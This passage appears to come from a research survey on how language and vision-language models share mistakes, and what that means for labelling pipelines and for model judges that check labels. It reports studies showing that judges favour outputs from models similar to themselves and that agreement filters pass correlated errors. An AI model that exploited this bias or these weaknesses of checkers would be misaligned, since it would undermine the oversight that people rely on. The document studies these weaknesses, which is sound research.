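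In the earlier example, the two 80% accurate models with shared errors agree on 79.2% of four-option questions. Chance agreement is 65.3%, so their CAPA is (79.2 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3) = 0.40. The 88.8% accurate models with independent errors also agree on about 79.2% of questions, but their CAPA is 0. CAPA therefore distinguishes two pairs that have nearly the same agreement rate.

CAPA still counts shared right answers as well as shared wrong ones. Suppose the two 80% accurate models were both wrong on 12% of questions but never chose the same wrong option. A filter would remove every wrong label, but their CAPA would be 0.19 because they would be right on the same questions more often than chance predicts.

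Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study judges that mark free-text answers without a reference solution. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, and a multiple-choice version of the same questions supplied the similarity scores and true accuracies. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received averaged 0.84. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for every judge. A model that checks labels may therefore favour a similar labeller, even one from a different company.

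In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 15 language tasks, then trained larger models on the small models' labels, in 12 pairings. The larger models' average accuracy rose by 7.4 points from 75.1%, although the small models had started only 4.1 points ahead. Training on correct labels would have raised it by 11.2 points. The gain was larger on tasks where the small and larger models were less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the accuracy gap between the two models.

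Part of the gain came from knowledge that only the labeller had. The student trained on the labeller's answers correctly answered 42.2% of the test questions that the labeller got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong. This suggests that a labeller unlike the student is useful for training as well as for filtering. But the evidence is correlational. To establish a cause, researchers would need to make one model less similar to another without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues regard as an open problem.

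The last analysis in "Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA, which measures how similar models' mistakes are after adjusting for their accuracy, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to make mistakes much less similar.

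### Measurements on models of 2026

The models in those two studies are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better response in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Effective number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
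| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three judges in the last row come from three different companies, and they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Suppose a labeller and a checker are each 92% accurate on two-option questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. Both are wrong on about 4.8% of questions, so removing the labels the checker disagrees with catches only 40% of the wrong ones and raises precision from 92% to 94.9%. If their errors were independent, precision would be 99.2%.

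Hossain and colleagues tested two possible explanations for why models make the same mistakes. Adjusting for how hard the open models found each item barely changed the correlation between frontier models on RewardBench. Training small judges with reinforcement learning on preference data slightly reduced their correlation, so such training alone doesn't explain the pattern either, and the cause remains unknown.

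Frontier judges and small open judges made nearly independent errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of voters, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of pairs, while a vote of just the three frontier judges from different companies was right on 93.3%. A weak checker can make the filter worse even if its errors are independent, because it rejects so many correct labels.

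In specialised subjects, the overlap can be higher still. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Results are mixed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the deviation scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, over 62 tasks, compared with 0.90 among eight weaker models. With so few tasks, the true correlation for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. The scores also measure how far each answer fell short, not whether two models gave the same wrong answer.

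Language models are also becoming more similar partly because they are improving. On a reading task, *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measured agreement beyond chance of 0.056 between pairs of 2024 models and 0.178 between pairs of 2026 models. Agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor over the same period. Higher agreement between newer models therefore does not prove that they share more mistakes, and the studies that count errors directly are better evidence of that.

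### Questions that every model gets wrong

The share of questions that every member gets wrong limits consensus relabelling by a large committee, since no vote on those questions can select the right answer. Chen (2026) measured this share, the "co-failure rate", in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Chen tested up to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models. Time limits, budget and missing answers reduced the number of models on some tests, to 18 for programming and 52 for multiple-choice science.

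| Questions | Answer format | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | free answer | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| MATH-Hard | free answer | 13 of 298 (4.4%) |
| Competitive programming | program | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | multiple choice | 0 of 130 |
| GPQA-Diamond | free answer | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |

The last two rows show the effect of question format. Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions and had five models grade the free answers. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the number of questions that every model got wrong rose from zero to ten. Guessing is a likely reason. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million. Finding no multiple-choice question that every model gets wrong is therefore weak evidence that the models know different things.

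Correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine the co-failure rate, which is how often all the models are wrong on the same question. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as independence predicts. With these figures, all three could be wrong together on 25% of questions, if the number of wrong models is always odd, or on none, if it is always even.

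In Chen's data, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 language models would fail on the same 2.1% of MATH-500 questions. The observed rate was 5.2%, about 2.5 times as high. There was no gap between the predicted and observed rates for pools of two models, but the gap grew as the pool got larger. These estimates rest on few questions, and the interval for the observed rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

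The co-failure rate limits how many correct labels a pipeline can recover by asking more models. It doesn't measure how often a unanimity filter passes wrong labels, because all 67 models can give different wrong answers to a problem, and the filter would then drop it. Chen also found that voting often fell short of the limit. Across 455 groups of three models, a majority vote on MMLU-Pro was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the members were about equally accurate, three different models beat three samples from the single best model by 2.7 points on average.

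### Predicting shared failures from ordinary text

Knowing in advance which models fail alike would make it easier to choose a checker. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict this without benchmark answers. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of responses. Texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately, and Tieman and Markou used the space saved to calculate a distance between models. They then repeated the process with the order of the bytes scrambled and removed the part of the distance that the scrambled text could explain. The remaining distance reflects how models arrange text, apart from which characters they use.

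They compared this distance with shared failures on ten benchmarks, where each model answered every question five times. Among pairs of answers in which at least one model was wrong, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They estimated the chance level from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers matched on the same questions. A wrong option that all the models tend to choose therefore raises the chance level too, so the score adjusted for chance mainly reflects similarities specific to the pair.

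Pairs of models that were further apart by compression distance shared fewer failures. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared failure averaged −0.22 across the ten benchmarks, with an interval from −0.31 to −0.12. It was −0.34 on GPQA-Diamond and negative on all ten benchmarks, though clearly different from zero on only four. Similarity of meaning, which most measures of text similarity capture, was a poor predictor. The adjusted rate of shared failure was about 0.14 for both the closest and the most distant pairs by meaning, but it fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs by compression distance to 0.086 for the most distant.

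The effect is too weak to show that a particular pair of models makes different mistakes. A correlation of −0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation in ranks that the other factors leave unexplained, and −0.22 accounts for about 5%. Even the most distant pairs shared more failures than chance would predict. The method could still help narrow a list of candidate checkers, because it needs only their text output. Tieman and Markou did not test whether committees chosen this way perform better.

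### A much lower figure for persistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported a more encouraging result in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They studied errors that a model repeats every time it answers, which self-consistency cannot detect. They counted an error only if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all had the same meaning and were wrong. The models answered science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA in free text. Llama3.1-70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such an error.

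This figure seems to conflict with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM because the two measure different things. The table shows several measures for the earlier pairs of models, each 80% accurate on four-option questions.

| Measure | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong: how often they match (Kim and colleagues) | 33% | 60% |
| CAPA (Goel and colleagues) | 0 | 0.40 |
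| Error correlation (Hossain and colleagues) | 0 | 0.50 |
| At least one wrong: how often both give the same wrong answer (Tieman and Markou, before the chance adjustment) | 4% | 26% |
| Labeller wrong: how often the checker gives the same wrong answer | 7% | 36% |

Like the denominator of the 9.6%, the last row's denominator includes questions that the second model gets right. Kim and colleagues leave those questions out. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, the second model was five times as large as the first and probably got many of the questions right.

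Requiring consistent answers lowers the figure further. If Llama gave the same wrong answer with 90% probability on each try, all 15 samples would repeat it about 21% of the time. Free-text answers also avoid the accidental matches that occur with four options. Suppose Llama was wrong on half of the questions Qwen persistently got wrong, gave the same wrong answer as Qwen on 40% of those, and did so consistently in half of those cases. The result would be 10%, close to the reported 9.6%, even though the models matched on 40% of the questions both got wrong. These inputs are invented, and the true overlap may be lower. The reported figure also comes from one pair of models, while Kim and colleagues averaged over thousands.

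9.6% is close to a lower limit for a filter that runs the checker once, because the filter would pass the errors that Llama repeats every time and some of those that Llama makes only occasionally.

Different models' errors in free-form answers can be related. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities, and the errors of single estimates from two different models correlated at 0.59. Models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than other models. But two estimates can both be too high without being equal, so a filter that requires exact matches would still drop many of them.

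Tan and colleagues also found that in the Qwen and Llama families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while persistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

The paper proposes a cross-model probe to detect these mistakes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. The method trains one probe on the activations of the model that wrote the answer and another on those of a second model that reads the question and answer, then takes a weighted average of the two scores. The second model needs only one pass through the text because it doesn't have to answer the question or give a verdict.

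Tan and colleagues scored each detector by how often it ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing would score 50%. For Llama3.1-8B on SciQ, a method based on variation between samples scored 88% on inconsistent errors but only 46% on persistent ones. A probe on the model itself scored 79% on the persistent errors, and adding a second model raised this to 87%. Among the second models compared for Qwen2.5-7B, a large one from another family helped most, raising the score from 82.5% to 87.9%, while a small one from the same family raised it to only 83.6%.

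The second model's activations therefore contain information about errors that the first model repeats with full confidence. Using this information in a pipeline requires access to both models' internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The probes also performed worse when trained on one question set and tested on the other, although the second model still helped.

### From benchmarks to unlabelled data

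All these measurements depend on an answer key, and keys contain mistakes. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Some near-unanimous errors are therefore faults in the benchmark, which matters more as models improve and their real errors become rarer. Faulty keys seem to explain less of the typical overlap. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of items as possible key errors, and removing them changed the shared error by only about 5%.

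Models may also have seen benchmark questions in training, and people chose those questions because they are clear and have one answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) studies forecasts instead. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, and removing questions whose outcomes might have leaked into training made little difference. But forecasting inflates these correlations, because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

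A pipeline's own questions have no answer key and may be quite unlike those in any benchmark. Benchmarks can suggest which pairs of models to avoid, but a rate of shared errors from one dataset is a poor substitute for measuring it on another. The three frontier judges averaged 92% accuracy on RewardBench but only 71% on a set of safety comparisons, where Hossain and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.60. A filter built from two judges with those averages would have a precision of about 75% on the safety set, compared with 95% on RewardBench.

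## Mistakes that vision-language models share

Most error rates measured so far come from text questions, but vision-language models can also share mistakes about what a picture shows. The clearest examples come from experiments that alter pictures of familiar things.

### Counting what is usually there

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, added a leg to pictures of animals, changed the number of stripes in well-known logos and made similar small edits to other subjects. They then asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" On 66 unaltered pictures, all five models answered every question correctly.

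| Pictures | Alteration | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | one row or column more or less | 2.3% |
| Car and shoe logos | different number of stripes, circles or other elements | 6.1% |
| National flags | one star or stripe more or less | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | one cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess and xiangqi openings | one piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
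| Optical illusions | half are originals, half have the opposite answer | 50.9% |

Average accuracy over the seven tasks was 17.05%, and 75.7% of the answers matched the familiar version. Of the wrong answers about animals, 94% gave the normal number of legs. Accuracy on the illusions was 50.9%, about what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions. Most of the models gave the textbook answer whether or not it was true of the picture.

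An agreement filter would do badly on such pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 miscounted the legs of every altered animal, so a filter that used either as its checker would discard every correct label. With other pairs, nearly all the labels that pass would be wrong. GPT-4.1 gave the normal number of legs 79.7% of the time and o4-mini 97.3%, so both must have given that answer on at least 77% of the questions. Since o4-mini was right on only 0.18%, at most about one in 400 of their shared labels could be correct.

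Self-consistency, which takes a model's most frequent answer over several runs, would not help much either. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times on all the tasks. On average, the most frequent answer came up in 93% of runs, but accuracy was only 18%. At least one of the five runs was right on 27% of questions. Asking the five models to double-check their answers raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points.

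Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.1% and reduced the share of familiar answers to 35.1%. This suggests that recognising the subject and its setting prompts the familiar answer. But accuracy rose only about half as much as the share of familiar answers fell, so the models often replaced a familiar answer with another mistake.

Newer models do better but still show the pattern. GPT-5 averaged 30.7% on the same tasks, with 84.7% on chess pieces and 4.8% on animals. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. It mostly used small counts to limit errors caused by poor counting ability. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. A majority vote among people who saw each altered picture for a few seconds was right 97.5%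 of the time. In 77% of their errors, the models gave the familiar count. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones, so a checker that scores well on ordinary pictures may still miss unusual ones.

The models answered these tests without reasoning first. Letting four open models reason raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points, and warning all 16 models that some images were altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The models overlooked missing parts more often than added ones, giving the familiar count for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed and 22% to 36% of the pictures with a part added.

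Suppose a labeller and a checker each match the average results in *CounterCount*, giving the correct count 49.5% of the time, the familiar but wrong count 39.1% of the time and another wrong answer 11.4% of the time. Even if their errors were independent, only about 61% of the labels they agreed on would be correct, because both models usually give the familiar count when they are wrong.

These rates show where wrong labels would be concentrated in an ordinary training set, but not the set's overall error rate, because three-legged birds are rare there. A filter that is accurate overall can still be wrong about most of the unusual pictures, the ones that could teach a model that the usual answer has exceptions.

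The problem extends beyond counting. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) also tested models on altered fashion logos, everyday objects and brain scans. In the scans, the tumour region was replaced with the same region from a different type of scan. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The test was harsher than the others because the prompts reminded the models of what is normally true. Crops and enlarged views of the altered region helped these two models, but on average they helped several open models only slightly or made them less accurate.

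### Why the evidence goes unused

An early explanation was that these mistakes came from the image encoder, the part of a VLM that converts a picture into numbers for the language model. In 2023 most open VLMs used CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures to captions. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for "CLIP-blind pairs", pairs of visibly different pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically. It automatically selected pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. A similarity of 1 means that the encodings of the two pictures point in the same direction.

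The researchers inspected the pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right, to form the MMVP benchmark. People answered 95.7% correctly. Models had to get both questions of a pair right to score, and all except GPT-4V and Gemini did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. The difficult features fell into nine patterns, including orientation, quantity and viewpoint. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which are both built on CLIP, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. If a labeller and a checker share such an encoder, both lack the same visual details.

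More recent studies suggest that the encoder often does capture the detail and the language model fails to use it. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured how much a model's answer depends on the part of the picture that the question is about. For a question about a spoon, the procedure has four steps:

1. A program extracts the main noun phrase, "a spoon", from the question.
2. An object detector finds the spoon, and a second model traces its outline. If the detector finds nothing with confidence, the whole picture counts as the region.
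3. The program blurs that region.
4. The VLM receives the question with the original picture and again with the blurred one, and the program compares the probabilities it gives to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word.

The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

VSI = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q),

where p is a token's probability with the original picture and q its probability with the blurred one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%. If blurring lowers "yes" to 60%, the index is 0.23. If it lowers "yes" only to 85%, the index is 0.01. Zhang calls a sample insensitive if its index is below 0.05, which in this example means that "yes" stays above 78%.

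Zhang tested six open VLMs on MMVP, POPE (questions about whether an object is present) and HallusionBench (questions about charts and illusions). Between 40% and 97% of samples were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark. The models still used the pictures to some extent. When Zhang blurred the whole picture in a test of one model, the insensitive share fell from about 42% to 6%.

The same samples tended to be insensitive for different models. Zhang ranked the samples by their index for each model and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.40, with 0.51 for models in the same family and 0.37 for models in different families. A correlation of 0.40 is well above chance but accounts for only about 16% of the variation in ranks. The correlation also varied by benchmark, from 0.55 on POPE to 0.32 on HallusionBench, where the detector often had trouble finding the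 right region in a chart.

To find out where the information was lost, Zhang took 83 samples that were insensitive for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, and trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's image encoder. The classifiers could tell blurred pictures from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoders' output therefore contained information about the blur, but the models' most probable token changed on only 2% to 11% of the samples.

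However, a model that uses the picture properly may have no reason to change its answer when the picture is blurred, since a blurred red car is still red. Low sensitivity to blur is also an unreliable sign of error. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, the error rate was 10.5% in the least sensitive fifth of samples and zero in the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, it was 15% in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive. The cases that matter most for a filter are those where models are insensitive, confident and wrong. Zhang shows six samples that three models all got wrong with confidence above 99% and an index below 0.01. The errors include denying that a visible object is there. On a yes-or-no question, an agreement filter would keep such a label.

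Other experiments tested whether the models' internal representations contained the correct answer. Vo and colleagues trained a classifier on the encoder output of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time, compared with 49.7% for the complete model, which answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. An image generator had added the fifth leg, so the classifier may have relied partly on traces of editing.

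In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked models about the colour, material and shape of objects in over 6,000 ordinary pictures, rather than altered ones. They applied a probe to the model's internal representation of the object's region at each layer to check whether the correct word, such as "red", ranked above the alternatives. They estimate that the necessary evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for mistakes by the probe. Increasing the models' attention to the object corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not. In a similar test on 14 open models, Alzahrani and colleagues raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.3 points.

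A checker with a different image encoder can therefore remove only some of the shared errors. If both language models tend to give the usual answer even when the visual evidence contradicts it, better evidence may not change their answers. However, the studies of models' internals used small open models, and the share of errors that comes from the image encoder rather than the language model may differ in the much larger models that companies now use as labellers.

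### Seventeen models that carry about three votes

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested whether a larger committee of models corrects the mistakes that two models share. It used 17 open VLMs from eight families and three sets of short-answer questions: VQAv2 (everyday pictures), TextVQA (reading text in pictures), and GQA (combining several facts about a scene). On VQAv2, the correlation between two models' scores across questions was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families.

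Bugaud calculated the number of independent voters from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which describe how much of the variation follows each independent pattern of errors. The square of the eigenvalues' sum, divided by the sum of their squares, is 17 if all the models err independently and 1 if they err identically. The results were 2.9 for VQAv2, 3.6 for TextVQA and 2.5 for GQA. The formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) gives lower numbers, between 1.6 and 2.0.

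Bugaud calls a question misleading if the committee's best model answers it correctly but the vote is wrong. Between 1.5% and 6.5% of questions were misleading. If the best model were the labeller, consensus relabelling would replace its correct labels on these questions with wrong ones. A filter that required all 17 models to agree would drop these questions.

Part of the problem is that some model families have more members than others. Five of the 17 models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL, so a mistake typical of that family could get five votes. Bugaud's hierarchical family voting reduces this advantage in two steps. First, the models within each family vote on one answer, and each model's vote has the weight ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy has a weight of 1.39, and one with 60% has a weight of 0.41. Then the families vote on the final answer, with weights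 calculated the same way from the accuracy of each family's joint answer.

Suppose all weights are equal, and five Qwen2.5-VL and two Qwen3-VL models answer "four", while two models each from the Molmo, LLaVA and InternVL families answer "five". The other four models give scattered answers. "Four" wins an ordinary vote by seven votes to six, but "five" wins under family voting by three families to two.

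| | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading questions | 2.5% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| Score of family voting on these questions | 26.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% |
| Best single model, all questions | 86.3% | 82.9% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary weighted vote | 86.7% | 85.9% | 64.0% |
| Family voting | 86.6% | 85.3% | 64.2% |
| Learned scoring of answers | 87.4% | 86.5% | 66.5% |
| Best available answer to each question | 95.1% | 94.2% | 83.4% |

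Family voting recovered about a quarter of the misleading questions on VQAv2 and GQA, and less than a fifth on TextVQA. The ordinary vote scores zero on these questions by definition, so no other rule can do worse on them. On VQAv2, these gains added about 0.65 points to overall accuracy, but family voting lost about 0.7 points on easier questions that the ordinary vote had answered correctly. It did worst on TextVQA because it gave more influence to families that read text poorly and less to Qwen2.5-VL, which reads it well.

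A milder correction reduces the weight of models from large families without limiting each family to one vote, and gives more weight to families with a strong member. It improved on the ordinary vote by 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three sets. The largest gains came from training a classifier to score each proposed answer by the number and quality of the models and families that support it. This classifier needs a gold set of thousands of questions with known answers, and even the simpler rules need a gold set to measure each model's accuracy. A pipeline without one cannot use these methods as Bugaud tested them.

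No voting rule came close to the score from choosing the best available answer to each question. Differences between families explain only a small part of this gap, since models from different families had a correlation of 0.53. Bugaud also tried a committee of only the best model from each of the eight families, which scored 86.6% on VQAv2, almost the same as all 17 models. The smaller committee uses less computation but doesn't correct the mistakes that all the families make.

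### When every model contradicts the answer key

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) looked at which wrong answers models choose. They tested InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and GPT-5-nano on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 four-option questions selected because answering them should require the picture. When two of the models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, which is similar to the rates for text models on four-option questions.

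When Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the answers across questions, the rate fell to 26–27%. That baseline is probably a little too low, because shuffling compares letters from different questions. The observed rate is still about twice the one in three expected if models chose randomly among a question's wrong options.

On 134 questions, or 8.9% of the benchmark, all the models that gave a readable answer chose the same option, but the answer key listed a different one. On 117 of these, all three models gave readable answers. An earlier version of the software had filled in missing answers from the answer key, which left only 12 such conflicts.

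Some of these questions may have a faulty answer key, as did most of the questions on which nearly all of Bradley's 37 text models chose the same "wrong" answer. The 8.9% is also of the same order as the rate of annotation errors that people found in a separate check of MMStar. But agreement among three models is much weaker evidence of a faulty key than agreement among nearly all of 37. The three can easily share a mistake, especially since two of them choose the same option on about two thirds of the questions they both get wrong.

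The high rate of matching errors does not show whether the models or the answer keys are wrong either, because if three models read a picture correctly and the key is wrong, their answers still count as matching errors. Faulty keys therefore raise both the number of conflicts and the error rate that seems to explain them. The types of question involved are also inconclusive. Conflicts were most common in questions about perception, at 11.6% for general impressions and 14.4% for fine details, but people who write answer keys can overlook small details too.

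Degtiarev and colleagues therefore call the 134 questions candidates and leave the decision to human reviewers. Consensus relabelling would replace the stored answer on all 134, overwriting correct answers along with faulty ones. The same uncertainty arises in a labelling pipeline when several checkers agree with one another and reject the label.

### Four kinds of shared visual error

These findings suggest four main reasons why two models give the same wrong answer about a picture. The examples in the table are invented.

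| Kind of error | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation over evidence | a table with three legs, labelled "four" | the answer is right for a normal version of the object |
| Answer from the wording | "What colour are the bananas?", labelled "yellow" when they are green | models give the same answer without the picture |
| Ambiguous question | "Which side is the bag on?", with no viewpoint given | people disagree as well |
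| Missing fine detail | 68 oranges, labelled "60" | a closer or sharper view can change the answer |

Errors that come from answering by expectation instead of looking at the image are especially hard for an agreement filter to catch, because the expectation favours one particular wrong answer. Two models with different training and different encoders can both miscount a table's legs as four because tables normally have four. The expectation can come from the picture rather than the question. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in the questions, the results barely changed. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise, raised average accuracy by 4.3 points.

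The wording of some questions suggests a likely answer. Degtiarev and colleagues tested for this by running the three models again without the pictures. On 20.2% of the MMStar questions, the models were as accurate without the picture as with it. Shuffling the results suggested that chance alone would produce 17.0%, so the excess is 3.2 points, mostly in mathematics and science. All three models were right without the picture on only 26 questions, and on 164 they were all wrong with and without it. The estimate is uncertain because GPT-5-nano gave no readable answer to two thirds of the questions when the picture was missing. If both models in a filter answer from the wording, their agreement is no evidence about the picture, even when the label is correct, and a model trained on many such labels may learn to ignore pictures.

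Two models may agree on an answer to an ambiguous question because they interpret the question the same way, as with the athlete's "left foot". *Hidden Clones* offers indirect evidence that such questions contribute to shared errors. VQAv2 scores an answer by how many of ten people gave it. The best model averaged 97.8% on questions that every model got right but only 78.9% on misleading ones, which suggests that people disagreed more about the latter. When a question is ambiguous, the models may have seen the image correctly, so rewriting the question may help more than adding another checker.

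Missing detail causes many errors, but models do not always make the same ones. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), even the strongest models counted the objects in a photograph exactly right only about 20% of the time when there were 61 to 80 of them, and models mostly counted too few. Two models' wrong counts often differ, so a filter that requires exact agreement removes many of them, but it also removes most of the questions about crowded scenes.

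A model can also answer from expectation when it cannot see a detail clearly. The models that Vo and colleagues tested were right on 17.6% of altered shoe logos but only 0.4% of altered car logos, perhaps because the badge is such a small part of a car picture. A model that cannot make out the badge can still recognise the car and give the number of rings its logo normally has, and a second model can make the same mistake.

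## What published data pipelines report about their filtered labels

Researchers chose the altered pictures to expose mistakes, so those tests do not show how many wrong labels end up in an ordinary dataset. Teams that used models to check labels while building datasets have published some of the missing figures. Their results are hard to compare because "agreement" can mean that two models gave the same answer, that people approved a finished item, or that other models' later answers matched the label.

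### How the pipelines filter

Some pipelines compare models' answers. In *SynthVision*, Panahi, merve and colleagues used two VLMs, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, to make 110,000 question-answer records from 119,000 medical images for less than $500. They report 93% agreement in cross-validation. The MHPR pipeline of Wang and colleagues sends a question to people unless three VLMs agree exactly. It also drops questions that plainly conflict with the picture's caption, but models wrote the captions too.

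In *WildSci* (Liu, Nathani and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model reads a scientific article and writes multiple-choice questions about it, and a later step rewrites them with up to ten options. A Qwen model and Mistral Small 24B then each answer every question four times without seeing the article. They can also reply "unanswerable", and the pipeline drops a question if most of the replies are "unanswerable". It sorts the remaining questions by how many of the eight answers match the label.

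Other pipelines show the checkers the finished item. In *StoryVideoQA*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 363,000 five-option questions about films and television series. The labeller, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote them from scripts matched to the subtitles. Three checkers (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash again) read the same text and the new question. The pipeline kept an item only if all three judged it correct and a majority then chose the labeller's answer from the options.

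*EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a points system to filter open questions about videos. GPT-4o writes each question, its answer and the supporting evidence from human-corrected, timed descriptions of events. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each give up to 10 points each for the question, the answer and the evidence, and a total of at least 25 out of 30 counts as acceptance. The pipeline follows the two models when they agree, and people decide when they don't. A label can therefore pass with 5 out of 10 for the answer if the question and evidence get full marks. *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (2025) describes MedSynVQA, a medical dataset whose filter also uses a points threshold but subtracts points for common faults. The paper reports that using a different model as the checker made the filter more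 robust.

Two papers used models to check existing answer keys. *CodecCap* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) filtered 9,443 questions from eight video benchmarks to create the test set VidCapQA. *Teach Me After You Learn It* (Zhai and Chen, 2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 to audit the reasoning questions in SciKnowEval, a science dataset, and corrected the key where both models agreed it was wrong.

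| Dataset | Labeller | Checkers | Rule | Keep rate | Quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthVision, Panahi and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 | the same pair | cross-model validation | about 92%, if each image had one record | 93% agreement between models |
| MHPR, Wang and colleagues | a language model | three VLMs | accept if all three agree; people review the rest | not given | people see only disputed items |
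| WildSci, Liu and colleagues | Qwen | Qwen and Mistral, four answers each | drop "unanswerable" questions; sort the rest by agreement | not given | two Gemini models answer 1,000 questions |
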